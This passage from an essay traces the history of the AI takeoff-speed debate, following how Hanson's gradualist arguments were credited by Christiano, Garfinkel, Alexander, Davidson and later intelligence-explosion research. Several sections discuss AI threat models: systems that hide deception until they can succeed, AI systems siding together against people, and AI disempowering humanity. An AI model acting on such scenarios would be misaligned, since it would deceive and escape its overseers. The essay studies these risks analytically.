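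He proposed making that last possibility easier to test by listing the abilities that AI still lacked. He took four from a book by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: understanding language as people do, building knowledge cumulatively, discovering new kinds of action, and managing one's own thinking. Martin thought that if an AI had the first three but was poor at the fourth, Christiano would expect it to be reasonably capable, while MIRI would expect it to be much less capable than an AI with all four. He found the first answer more intuitive but didn't know how far to trust that intuition.

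One reader noted that the order of automation also matters. If AI learns to do AI research before it learns to teach or drive, the world might look fairly normal until shortly before a foom. Martin agreed that a group might keep its progress inside the laboratory, but he thought it would need a lead of years or an unusual threshold. His essay quotes a scenario in which the leading companies stop publishing and one of them gets a year ahead. Spying, sales and leaks then cut the lead to six months. By that time, research is moving 30 to 300 times as fast as progress did during the Industrial Revolution, so the shorter lead can be a larger technological advantage, equal to 15 to 150 years of progress at the Industrial Revolution's pace.

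Martin's omission of Hanson is harder to explain than Adamczewski's. Martin quotes Yudkowsky at length from 2008 to represent the old view. He explains that most technologies depend on many smaller innovations and notes that Yudkowsky explicitly rejected this in 2008, but he doesn't say who had been arguing for it. He also discusses Christiano, Bostrom, MacAskill and Rob Bensinger by name. His list of further reading includes Christiano's "original post" and Matthew Barnett's *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, but not the debate between Hanson and Yudkowsky.

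The most likely explanation is that he met the argument through Christiano. He says the essay grew out of conversations and relied heavily on scattered comments, blog posts and podcast interviews. A reader who started there could easily think the gradualist side of the argument began in 2018.

There is also a difference of substance. Martin uses the term "growth mode", but he calls progress discontinuous when it switches to a new mode, and continuous when a single accelerating trend covers the whole period. In such a trend, the first doubling might take 20 years and each later one a fifth less time than the one before:

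20 + 16 + 12.8 + 10.24 + ... = 100

In theory, growth therefore becomes infinite after 100 years without ever leaving its original path. Hanson had instead described steady doubling times, with a few switches from one to another. If the next switch were abrupt, it would be a discontinuity by Martin's definition, even if thousands of firms shared in the growth. Anyone citing Hanson as a straightforward ally would have needed to add some explanation.

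### Garfinkel names the earlier critics

Garfinkel gave the most explicit credit to Hanson's side of the debate in these years. His interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020) was published in July 2020, about a year after he recorded it. In it, he explained why he no longer found the central argument of *Superintelligence* very compelling, although he still considered AI safety and governance high priorities. He then answered readers' questions, giving his reasons and saying who he thought had been first.

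In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel explained the two parts of his case with the example of a robot that cleans houses. First, the robot's goals and abilities develop together during training. If its designers reward it only for reducing dust, they will notice the mistake long before it can take over the world, and probably before it can use a door handle. Second, for many jobs, designers can't write down a simple reward that works, so they have to make some progress on teaching machines what people want before they can sell a useful robot.

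Continuous progress strengthens both points. Under foom, one training run might produce a system that looks harmless until it is powerful enough to act. Garfinkel instead expected developers to spend several years training a great many moderately capable systems for different jobs. If a training method tended to produce deceptive systems, he expected people to see some failed attempts at deception first.

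A reader named Elliot wasn't convinced. He wrote that an AI might look aligned while it is weaker than people, because some small error in its goals matters only once it becomes the most powerful agent on Earth, a situation no training environment can quite reproduce. He also asked whether a lead of a few months would be enough for one system to take control in a fairly smooth takeoff. Garfinkel replied that smoother progress made it harder to explain how one group could get so far ahead, but he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for that to happen.

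The disagreement is about whether weaker systems fail in similar ways to stronger ones. A robot that tries to hide broken dishes would be a useful warning about deception, but people would learn much less from it about a system that never tries to deceive anyone until it can succeed. Garfinkel's argument gives good reason to expect some warnings, but not to assume that they will include the decisive one.

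Garfinkel didn't think having many AI systems would make people safe. If most of them were willing to cause human extinction, he wouldn't count on them to restrain one another, just as endangered gorillas shouldn't count on wars between human communities to protect them. He thought the main benefit of smooth progress was the chance to notice and correct mistakes. Hanson had put much more trust in competition and law to keep powerful agents in check.

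Garfinkel and Hanson were closer on how hard it is to shape a distant transition. Garfinkel thought people long before the Neolithic Revolution had little chance of steering it, because if farming gave one group an advantage, other groups had to adopt it or lose influence, even if they preferred hunting. Hanson made a similar point with his comparison to people in the year 1000 preparing for nuclear war. But Garfinkel agreed with Elliot that the comparison is weaker if AI development is sudden, because one group could then have enormous influence over the result. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century at 0.1% to 1%, and considered that high enough to justify a lot of work.

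Credit came up because Wei Dai, a longtime LessWrong contributor, objected to one of Garfinkel's slides. Dai thought it implied that nobody had noticed problems with the classic arguments, and he linked to several of his own earlier criticisms. Garfinkel said he hadn't meant that and pointed out that he had mentioned Hanson and Grace in the podcast as people who "wrote good critiques more than a decade ago".

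Garfinkel's answer reaches the highest level of credit because it acknowledges that Hanson's criticism came early. Garfinkel didn't say which of Hanson's arguments were good or that Hanson had influenced him. In the same answer, he said that Christiano's 2018 essay seemed to have done a lot to shift opinion, but he saw no clear reason why someone couldn't have written it in the mid-2000s. He later added that many of the arguments for continuous progress could have appeared more than ten years earlier, and that some had.

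### When did people change their minds?

If the arguments were old, something else must explain why so many people accepted them around 2018. Garfinkel doubted that new evidence was enough, because machine learning had already largely displaced older approaches to AI by the time *Superintelligence* came out in 2014. He thought people had deferred too much to one another and put too little effort into criticizing the book's arguments in the years after its release, but he admitted he was still confused about what had happened.

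Another participant in the discussion remembered a different sequence. By the summer of 2017, before Christiano's essay, this person had heard staff at important organizations say that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". That same summer, Hanson complained that everyone took foom for granted. Both reports could be accurate, since Hanson had searched for published discussion, while the participant was describing talk inside organizations and at private events.

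The same participant doubted that many individuals had changed their minds, and suggested that newer researchers, who tended to agree more with Christiano than with MIRI, might have become prominent. The participant first attributed this to an influx of people trained in machine learning, but Shah pointed out that he had been studying programming languages, Adam Gleave had worked on distributed systems, and Christiano had studied theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had chosen machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach. He remembered a broader change in opinion, closer to the one Garfinkel remembered.

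These recollections make it hard to trace influence from published texts. Shah's nomination is a direct statement about one post and one reader. If others changed their minds in conversation a year earlier, the 2018 essays may have given them something to cite for a view they already held. Hanson could have influenced some of those conversations, but there is no mention of this in either account. The participant who recalled the conversations did list the Yudkowsky–Hanson debate among the key older writings on takeoff speeds, and so named Hanson as a party to that debate.

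### Growth research and forum posts

Researchers studying economic growth had a different reason to cite Hanson. They had to explain where their data and models came from, and his growth paper was an obvious predecessor. The essay from Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, that acknowledges Hanson's influence is David Roodman's 2020 study of the long-run growth of the world economy.

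Better citation habits are only part of the explanation. Hanson's work on growth was a single paper with a dataset and a formula that other researchers could test or improve. His case against foom was spread over blog posts, replies and emails, and its main ideas were easy to repeat without reading them. Roodman's acknowledgment can't make up for a missing citation on takeoff, because someone who learned about Hanson from a study of growth might never discover that he had argued against foom.

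The texts in this table argued for continuous takeoff, documented its spread, or studied the economic history behind it. They are prominent examples, not a random sample, so counting the rows can't show how often gradualists named Hanson.

| Text | Main point | Credit to Hanson |
|---|---|---|
| Shah's nomination of Grace | Her post moved him towards continuous takeoff | Not named |
| Adamczewski, abstract | Christiano and Grace drop the jump but keep alignment as the danger | Not named |
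| *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* | The old argument is compatible with gradual progress beforehand | Not named, although Yudkowsky is quoted from 2008 |
| Garfinkel, answers to readers | Smooth progress gives people chances to notice mistakes | Acknowledged as an early critic |
| A participant's reply to Garfinkel | Views had already changed by 2017, or new people held them | Named as a party to the debate |
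| Roodman's growth study | The long-run growth of the world economy | Acknowledged as first and as an influence, on growth only |

Garfinkel had to look at earlier work because he was asking why opinion had changed, and Roodman because he was building on existing models. Shah was recording what had persuaded him, so he had little reason to mention anyone else. Martin is the exception, since he went back to Yudkowsky's 2008 argument but didn't mention Hanson, whom Yudkowsky had been arguing with.

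## 2021–2022: the lineage is named and Hanson says he is no longer engaged

In September 2021, Yudkowsky compared Hanson's 2008 arguments with Christiano's from 2018, which few gradualists had done in print. He meant the comparison as a criticism, since he thought both men were wrong in the same way. In April 2022, Alexander described Christiano as Hanson's successor. That June, Hanson wrote that nobody in the debate seemed to have engaged with him for years.

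### The argument on Discord

The 2021 exchange grew out of an earlier conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who said that Yudkowsky's early writing on self-improvement had relied too much on an abstraction. Ngo thought Christiano had strong arguments that AI would make substantial progress before self-improvement took over, and asked how far they had changed Yudkowsky's mind. Yudkowsky didn't remember Christiano changing it at all, though events such as AlphaZero had. Ngo credited this gradualist argument to Christiano, even though he was talking to the person Hanson had debated. The credit was fair, because the argument is closer to Christiano's point about slightly worse versions than to anything Hanson argued.

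Ngo also asked Yudkowsky to respond to Christiano's 2018 essay. On 14 September Yudkowsky typed out his objections on Discord as he read, and Christiano joined him that night. MIRI published the transcript on 22 November as Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021). The two talked again on 20 and 21 September with Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, and that discussion was published as Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky.

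Cotra helped Yudkowsky and Christiano find the clearest version of their disagreement, which was about how long an AI system would need to improve itself to superintelligence without human help. For today's systems, that time may be infinite. Cotra suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to drop from infinity to something quite short, while Christiano expected it to drop to something long and then keep falling. Christiano said this was probably the main disagreement, and guessed that the time might halve each year. Yudkowsky accepted that an AI needing two years would come before one needing two hours, but not that the gap between them would clearly be more than two years.

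Some simple calculus shows why that matters. Suppose the time to foom halves every d years. A project that waits will have a faster system but a later start, and the first project to finish is the one whose system takes

d / ln 2 ≈ 1.44 d

If d is one year, as Christiano guessed, the winning system needs about 17 months to foom. Getting from two years down to two hours takes about 13 halvings. If all of them happen within a month, the winning system needs a little over three days. The time to foom falls smoothly in both cases, so showing that a weaker system will come first doesn't rule out a very fast takeoff.

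Yudkowsky expected a steep drop because feedback loops are extremely sensitive near a threshold. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, he used the example of a nuclear pile, where each generation of neutrons is some multiple of the last. After 10,000 generations, a million neutrons dwindle to about 45 if the multiple is 0.999, but grow to about 22 billion if it is 1.001.

Christiano asked why AI should overtake human researchers only once it could double its abilities in ten seconds, and not when it was roughly as fast as they were. He expected doublings to take about a year each while people did most of the work, then six months, then three. This is a good reply if weak AI already adds something to research, but it is less convincing if AI contributes almost nothing until it can do the whole job, which was nearer to Yudkowsky's view. Yudkowsky also doubted that anyone could measure the speed of AI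 research, and asked what the vertical axis of a graph of it would be.

In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Alexander found the nuclear comparison confusing because nothing in AI corresponds to neutrons being lost. He thought it made more sense to ask whether gains in intelligence would outpace the growing difficulty of further improvements. Hanson had raised almost the same problem in 1998, and nobody had solved it since.

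They also argued over evidence from Go. Christiano first estimated that DeepMind's programs had put the field five or six years ahead of schedule, then rechecked the figures. Earlier programs had gained about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against one another. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012, so it had made 16 years of progress at the earlier rate in about five years. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, Christiano settled on about ten years ahead and agreed that this was a lot bigger than five.

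By AI Impacts' standards, that is on the border of a large discontinuity. It supports Yudkowsky's claim that the jump was real, but Christiano argued that it happened because very few people had been trying to build better Go programs. He expected large jumps to become much rarer once a technology had a big industry behind it. Yudkowsky replied that inventors often succeed just outside the areas that attract investment, as the Wright brothers did.

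### What Yudkowsky said about Hanson

Yudkowsky used Hanson's name mostly to mark one end of a scale. He referred three times to an "Eliezer-Hanson axis", and said that AI between 2015 and 2020 had turned out even further from Hanson's end than he himself had expected. He counted this as his own mistake, though it was an easy one to admit because it made Hanson, his old opponent, look worse.

His longest comment on Hanson comes near the end of his notes on Christiano's essay. He wrote that the essay seemed to come from the same "hostile universe" as Hanson's side of the foom debate. In his view, both men showed only that fast takeoff didn't have to happen, and then treated slow takeoff as the default. He thought the people who found Christiano convincing were the sort who had believed Hanson in 2008 and hadn't seen AlphaGo or the language model GPT-3 coming.

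He then listed several of Hanson's expectations as refuted:

- AI systems would be specific to particular domains.
- Progress in games such as Go would be smooth.
- Somebody else would have a system 90% as good as AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, before DeepMind built it.
- AI as general as GPT-3 wouldn't appear.

In the following week's conversation (Christiano and colleagues), Yudkowsky mentioned Hanson twice more. He imagined predicting, 20,000 years ago, that humans would one day land on the moon, and said that Hanson and Christiano would both have objected strongly. He also thought that Hanson had made a mistake in the foom debate like one made by Kurzweil, who trusted smooth graphs without asking what might change the underlying process. In later comments to Christiano, Yudkowsky was kinder and distinguished Christiano from the people who had nodded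 along with Hanson, but he still claimed that history had favored his own side of the 2008 debate.

Christiano defended his own forecasts and did not mention Hanson in his replies. He thought Yudkowsky's outlook had led to worse predictions about 2015 to 2020 than his own had. He also objected to people claiming that events had proved them right when they had not said beforehand what they expected. The same objection applies to what Yudkowsky said about Hanson, because Yudkowsky gave no dates or numbers from 2008 by which to score either side.

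GPT-3 counts against Hanson, who thought that most of the value in AI would come from many specific tools. It counts much less against Christiano, who allowed for a general system as long as a slightly worse one came first, and GPT-3 followed a weaker GPT-2. One of Alexander's readers pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend on a standard test of language prediction. Another replied that nobody could have predicted from the test score when a model would become useful. So GPT-3 is fair evidence that Hanson underestimated generality, but it isn't good evidence that progress will be sudden. Yudkowsky weakened his criticism by writing as if underestimating generality and expecting gradual progress were the same mistake.

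Despite his hostility, Yudkowsky gave Hanson more specific credit than did many people who agreed with Hanson. He said what Hanson had argued and which of Christiano's moves resembled it, so his credit reaches the third level of the scale.

Yudkowsky and Christiano wanted to settle some of this by betting, but struggled to find a bet because Yudkowsky expected most trends to continue normally until shortly before the end of the world, so their predictions for the next few years were often the same. According to Alexander, they finally bet on how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely to happen early than Christiano did. Alexander wasn't sure how this related to takeoff, and thought that a win for Yudkowsky should change people's views only a little.

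### The gradualist torch

Alexander's essay of April 2022 contains the clearest statement of the lineage from Hanson to Christiano. It opens with a section called "Yudkowsky Contra Hanson", where he says that the 2008 debate has "a kind of iconic status" among transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to exceed human limits. He then writes that "the gradualist torch has passed to Paul Christiano". This acknowledges Hanson as the earlier advocate, so it reaches the highest level on the scale.

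However, this acknowledgment comes from Alexander, not Christiano. Alexander says who argued for the position first but not where Christiano got his arguments, and Christiano could have taken up the position without drawing on Hanson's work. Alexander does list the agricultural and industrial revolutions among Christiano's preferred comparisons, and these were also Hanson's. But any economist looking for earlier changes of that size would probably choose the same two.

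Alexander explained the handover by saying that Hanson had expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, and that machine learning had since advanced much faster than uploading. He thought this probably made Hanson's position less relevant than it had been in 2008. This is a sound reason to stop relying on Hanson's forecast of brain emulations, but his arguments about leaks, shared innovation and small insights don't depend on that forecast, and Christiano's case lacked them.

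Alexander also made Hanson's view sound more gradual than it was, since Hanson expected the next transition to take only about a decade. Christiano's position is easy to misread in the same way. Alexander hadn't realized until he talked to Christiano that Christiano still gave fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, and he concluded that "gradualist" was a relative term.

He judged the 2021 debate as "Paul absolutely, Eliezer directionally", meaning that most people still leaned towards Christiano but had moved towards Yudkowsky. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Christiano's growth test a 69% chance of coming true, about 4% lower than before the debate. In a small survey on a scale from 1 (strongly Christiano) to 9 (strongly Yudkowsky), the median answer rose from the midpoint of 5 to 7. These results don't establish who was right, but they show that gradualism still had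 serious opposition in 2022 and was not a consensus that had quietly absorbed Hanson's ideas.

### Hanson asks what he is missing

Hanson returned to the subject that May with "Foom Update" on Overcoming Bias, which argued that recent progress in AI hadn't made foom look any likelier. In June he posted a broader essay there, "Why Not Wait On AI Risk?" He wrote that he had at least been part of the early conversation about AI risk, as a skeptic, but that it had since become much larger and "it seems years since others in this convo engaged me on it".

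Hanson acknowledged his own part in this. He said he had read only a small fraction of what people had written since and might be missing something they all understood. He also blamed funding, saying that far more money was available to advocates than to skeptics.

Hanson's complaint was about engagement, and he didn't say that the gradualists had taken their view from him or that anyone owed him credit for it. He noticed that many AI risk experts now rejected Yudkowsky's extreme scenarios, but he didn't claim that he had been right all along. He said he was "honestly puzzled" that they still thought the work so urgent, and asked why early efforts to control AI were especially valuable if AI wasn't unusually lumpy.

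Hanson himself pictured many competing suppliers whose systems improve gradually and slowly take over particular tasks. If an AI that schedules taxis stopped sending them where passengers were waiting, the firm would notice and replace it. An AI running a whole firm or an army could do more damage before its owners cut it off, but people already live with the danger of coups by human managers and generals. He thought that competition, along with liability insurance for harm to bystanders, mostly dealt with such problems. Insurance is the weakest part of his argument, since it can't compensate anyone for a loss that also destroys the insurers.

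He also refined his argument about lumpiness. Change is often lumpy within a small area of technology, but the lumps even out over a wider one. For example, if one of a hundred equal sectors in an economy doubles its output overnight, total output rises by only 1%. Foom would require a breakthrough that was large relative to all mental tasks together, which Hanson thought would be very unusual in the history of innovation. The argument works well for inventions that each help with one kind of task, but people who expect foom think general intelligence would improve most sectors at once.

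Hanson's complaint that others no longer engaged with him was mostly accurate. Christiano had answered him point by point in 2019, and AI Impacts had interviewed Hanson that September, but both exchanges were nearly three years old. Garfinkel had praised Hanson's early critiques in 2020, but that did not answer his current ones.

### "Hanson should go read what they wrote"

Someone shared the essay on LessWrong as *Linkpost* (2022), and the longest reply came from a commenter who felt no particular motivation to engage with it. He thought Hanson was giving his own argument for safety instead of addressing the arguments for risk. He pointed out that many people who didn't expect lumpy progress, "such as Paul Christiano", still worried about AI coups. He said Hanson should read them and identify the premise he rejected.

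The commenter was almost certainly Daniel Kokotajlo, who had checked Christiano's growth test against history for AI Impacts. The commenter apologizes for never having finished writing *What 2026 looks like*, a story Kokotajlo published in 2021.

Kokotajlo directed Hanson to Christiano for an account of danger without foom, overlooking that Hanson had already engaged with some of Christiano's work. Hanson's 2019 reply to *What failure looks like* had named the premise he doubted, which concerned the cost of capable agents. But Hanson was still aiming most of his criticism at people who believed in foom. His 2022 essay names only Yudkowsky and Bostrom as opponents and mentions neither Christiano nor the 2019 exchange, so a reader could easily conclude that he had never looked at the gradualists' case.

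Although he said he wasn't motivated, Kokotajlo argued with Hanson at some length. He thought AI systems with different goals would still find it natural to side with one another against people, as European colonizers did against native populations even while fighting among themselves. As AI kept gaining power, humans would become less useful as allies. There might not even be rival factions if most systems were copies of one model.

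Someone who appears to be Hanson replied that he could believe AI would become powerful, but not that AI systems would naturally form a coalition against people. When Kokotajlo compared humans to horses, the same person answered that horses hadn't built humans and put each one to work for a particular horse.

Kokotajlo then invented an island called Atlantis, which European explorers reach in 1500. Its cliffs make invasion by sea almost impossible. The Atlanteans' religion forbids them to learn European ideas, but they hire Europeans as servants and craftsmen. By 1800 the Europeans outnumber the Atlanteans 100 to 1 and run nearly the whole economy. Kokotajlo thought the Atlanteans should have been frightened in 1500, even though the change was gradual and the newcomers began as employees.

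The story is a good argument against the idea that a slow start and a position of service are enough to keep people safe. It is less effective against Hanson's point that people build AI, because the Europeans arrive with their own loyalties, whereas developers have some influence over what an AI wants. Kokotajlo agreed that this influence was a huge advantage, but only if people solved alignment or limited what AI could do.

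### Whether the work could wait

Hanson had asked partly about timing, and the newer work answered that less well than it explained why AI might be dangerous without foom. In Christiano and colleagues, Christiano said his basic worry about alignment had almost nothing to do with the speed of takeoff. He argued that people can easily create new competitors with different goals, and that avoiding this takes deliberate effort. But he added that fast takeoffs were a big reason advance preparation was more useful. He thereby conceded part of Hanson's point, since anyone who gives up foom should also lower their estimate of how useful early work is.

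How far to lower it depends heavily on dates. Hanson wanted people to invest their money and spend it later, when they could see concrete problems. When AI Impacts interviewed him, he expected to have at least about a century, in which a dollar would grow to about $130 at an assumed return of 5% a year. Kokotajlo expected the catastrophe in his story to come in 2027 or 2028. Over five years the same dollar would grow to $1.28, and more money can't fit a ten-year series of experiments into five years. Hanson and Kokotajlo could therefore agree entirely about the shape of takeoff and still be right to give opposite advice, given the dates each expected.

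One LessWrong reader, who expected transformative AI within decades, thought Hanson's argument was pretty good for a world in which it doesn't arrive this century. A reply, apparently also from Hanson, said an early date wasn't enough, because there also had to be something useful to do now. That is a fair test, and neither Christiano's remark nor Kokotajlo's story meets it directly.

Alexander suggested that people who expect a slow takeoff should spend less effort on getting every technical detail right in advance and more on being able to influence governments and companies. He ended with Raemon's view that a slow takeoff is potentially more frightening than a fast one, because ordinary machine learning systems might kill everyone before any self-improving system appeared. Preparing for that would mean studying systems much like the ones developers already had.

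Gradual progress also undercuts Hanson's own reason for waiting. He thought that controlling a technology usually depends on knowing its details, so he wanted to see how AI did concrete tasks before anyone planned how to control it. If each system resembles the one before, researchers could already learn some of those details in 2022 by testing existing models.

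## 2023–2026: faster continuous takeoffs and later accounts of the debate

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gave the gradualists a detailed numerical model of takeoff in *What a compute-centric framework says about takeoff speeds*. In the model's median estimate, AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to being able to automate all of them.

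### Davidson's three-year takeoff

Davidson put world output at about $100 trillion a year, with roughly half going to labor, so even the starting point, automating a fifth of that work, would be worth about $10 trillion a year. He thought that by the end point AI could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it wanted to. He expected AI to far surpass people at nearly everything less than a year after that.

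The model measures progress by the effective compute in the largest training run:

effective compute = software × computation per dollar × dollars spent

Effective compute counts better algorithms as extra hardware, so an algorithm that does the same job with a tenth of the computation multiplies effective compute by ten. Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10,000 times as much effective compute as training AI able to do a fifth of them, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible.

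People could cross that gap on their own by improving software and chips and by spending more. But AI also speeds things up. As it automates parts of software and hardware research, both improve faster, and as it raises world output, there is more money for training runs. Davidson estimated the length of takeoff in stages:

| What the estimate includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| Human investment only, in a simple model | 8 |
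| Human investment only, with more bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI automation as well | 5 |
| A range of possible inputs instead of best guesses | 4 |
| The chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work | 3 |

Automation more than halves the length of takeoff without any sudden breakthrough. Some invented numbers show how this can happen. A gap of 10,000 is four factors of ten. If the first takes two years to cross, and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the whole gap takes

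2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 = 3.75 years

The last factor of ten takes only three months, but AI still passes through every level in between. Davidson's median takeoff lasts three years, which is shorter than the four-year interval in Christiano's test, so a takeoff at that pace could fail the test without containing any jumps.

The three-year figure is very uncertain. Davidson's simulations gave a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than about ten months and a 10% chance of one longer than twelve years. They also can't show that progress will be continuous, because he assumed that capabilities improve continuously with research effort. He made some allowance for sudden progress in his personal estimates, which gave a 10% chance of a takeoff of 0.3 years or less. But someone who expects a new kind of algorithm to overtake today's methods can accept his calculations and still expect foom.

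Like Hanson, Davidson treated takeoff as a problem in the economics of growth. He also thought his model fitted many narrow AIs working together better than one general AI, which is closer to Hanson's picture than to Yudkowsky's. But Hanson expected improvements to come from all over the economy, during a transition of about a decade that was probably a century or more away. AI research itself played a much larger part in Davidson's model, and the model's median date for AI that can do everything was 2043. The model also placed all AI systems on one scale, which they climb with more computation and better algorithms, whereas Hanson thought most of the value would come from many specific tools. It gave no figure for how far the leading project would get ahead of its rivals, which was what Hanson and Yudkowsky had mostly argued about.

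In his acknowledgements, Davidson especially thanked Carl Shulman "for introducing many of the core ideas". He thanked 27 other people for feedback, including Christiano and Yudkowsky, but not Hanson. Acknowledgements record who helped with a report, so leaving Hanson out of them isn't a failure to credit his arguments. The foom debate could have influenced Davidson's model through Shulman, who had written two guest posts included in the collected debate.

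### What people remembered of Hanson's view

Raemon's complaint in 2024 about the term "slow takeoff" started a long discussion on LessWrong about what to measure instead. One commenter cared most about the time between the first AI useful enough to transform the world and AI that is generally superhuman. He pointed out that this time could be very short even if progress were smooth. For example, if superintelligence needs an enormous training run and the first transformative AI needs a third as much computation, both may be decades away because the hardware doesn't exist yet, but they could arrive within a year of each other.

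Another commenter thought this left out the point closest to what Hanson had meant in the foom debate, which was how fast AI improves compared with people. Humans can use AI systems, learn from them and share ideas about how they work. If those connections are strong, people's abilities will rise along with the machines', and even very rapid progress may not leave people behind. The commenter thought the connections would probably break, and expected a sharp foom, but still credited Hanson at the third level of the scale for his argument about sharing and leaks, which the 2018 essays had hardly used.

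Other readers remembered Hanson less favorably. In a comment under *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, one recalled Hanson's model as implying that deep learning couldn't possibly work, because each skill would need its own custom engineering, and cited Hanson's admiration for Cyc. In another LessWrong discussion, someone who used Davidson's model wrote that Hanson's views had seemed much more plausible before the rise of large general models, and that the debate was now between Yudkowsky and people like Christiano. As with GPT-3, though, the success of deep learning counts much more against Hanson's view of how people would build AI than against his arguments about whether rivals can keep up.

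In 2024, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works on AI risk, wrote an essay about Hanson, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, but it addressed a different criticism of his. Hanson had accused people of treating future AIs as a hostile out-group while worrying much less about future humans. He argued that human values have changed enormously, mostly through competition and chance rather than careful reflection, and will keep changing even without AI. He also expected AIs to resemble people fairly closely, because they would fill roles shaped for people and face the same laws.

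Carlsmith thought Hanson was too quick to infer that AIs that fit into the economy would have values like ours. He also thought Hanson too readily assumed that laws would still protect people once AIs held most of the hard power. But he agreed that Hanson had found an uncomfortable problem. If the values of future humans would horrify us even on full reflection, then caring about the future seems to require controlling those humans too. One reader replied that Carlsmith had missed Hanson's argument that AIs won't naturally unite against people, just as clever people don't unite against everyone else.

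That is serious engagement, and it came two years after Hanson complained that he no longer got any. It also reaches the third level of credit, but for an argument about values and control. A reader would not learn from the essay that Hanson was an early advocate of a broad takeoff.

Some researchers still expected foom. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued that a small team could go from unimpressive AI to superintelligence very quickly by finding an approach different from today's language models. He knew that most safety researchers by then expected something more gradual.

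Hanson doesn't appear to have said since 2023, in posts or interviews, that safety researchers adopted his view of takeoff or owe him credit for it, though he writes and speaks so much that a passing remark could easily escape notice. In his 2023 essay *What are reasonable AI fears*, he called foom an eventuality "about which I've long expressed great skepticism", but he didn't complain about anyone who came to share that skepticism. By late 2026 he was mostly writing about culture and morality. Of the twelve posts on his blog between 18 September and 26 October, one was plainly about AI, and its title, "Don't Other AIs", repeats the accusation that Carlsmith had answered.

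### The intelligence explosion returns

Meanwhile, people who expected continuous progress were again discussing an intelligence explosion. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, a 2025 paper from the research group Forethought, predicted that AI able to replace human researchers would compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. It treated AI takeover as only one of the challenges this acceleration would bring.

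In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (September 2026), Chan, Winter and colleagues urged governments to prepare for that possibility. Their co-authors included Davidson, the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They described AI progress so far as "rapid but largely steady", and worried that automated research might compress years of progress into months or less.

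Much of their case depends on the problem Hanson had raised in 1998, that each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Chan and colleagues compare λ, which measures how much extra research labor helps, with β, which measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They assume that AI does all the research and that software twice as good provides twice as much research labor. Progress then speeds up if

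r = λ/β > 1

and fades if r is below 1. They take their estimates from earlier work on three areas of AI research, where the central values of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. In two of the three, the range of likely values also extends below 1, so the evidence leans towards acceleration without settling the matter.

Averaging the central estimates gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, progress is ten times as fast after about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's rate takes five weeks. The curve has no jump. The calculation leaves out shortages of data and computing power. The estimates also come from years in which computing power was growing quickly, so they may attribute to better software some gains that came from more hardware.

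Taken literally, the same equation implies that software becomes infinitely good after about 19 months. Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that such runaway growth is harder to achieve than recent economic models suggest. Runaway growth requires the time for each trip around the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, as it did in Yudkowsky's 1998 illustration with computer speeds.

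Suppose instead that each generation of AI takes three months to train, and that the improvement factor doubles each time, from 2 to 4 to 8 and so on. AI is 1,024 times as capable after one year and about 69 billion times as capable after two, but its capability never becomes infinite. This case is also awkward for gradualists because the eighth system is 256 times as capable as the seventh, so the seventh isn't just a slightly worse version. Chan and colleagues mention that developers can keep improving a model after its main training run, which might provide the intermediate versions.

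### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether AI already improves itself enough for progress to keep accelerating without additional people or computing power. They measured capability by an index of benchmark results from the research group Epoch AI. Their condition is

return to research × e × 6.5 > 1

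where e is the proportional gain in research effort from one more point on the index, and 6.5 is their estimate of how strongly better algorithms raise capability. They put the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort had both been roughly tripling each year. AI therefore has to add at least 15% to research effort for every point it gains.

Cunningham and colleagues estimated the actual figure at about 9%. Anthropic's Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and the company's engineers reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, which the researchers thought was very likely an overestimate. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold productivity gain over the same 16 points.

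This is decent evidence that the loop wasn't sustaining itself over that period as a whole, but the average doesn't rule out a recent change. If the first 12 points had each added 4% to productivity and the last four had each added 26%, the total increase would still be fourfold, and the newest models would already be well past the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say there is ample evidence that the return has been rising. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% in about half a year.

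Cunningham and colleagues also give reasons why an acceleration might stall. For example, if training a model involves two necessary processes, each using half of the computation, and AI makes one of them a thousand times as efficient, the total computation still falls by only about half. Hanson had made a similar point in 2022 about breakthroughs in small areas of technology.

An acceleration might also stay narrow, with AI getting better quickly at improving algorithms, where results are easy to check, but only slowly at most other work. World output would then hardly change, as Yudkowsky had expected for other reasons, and Christiano's test would give no warning.

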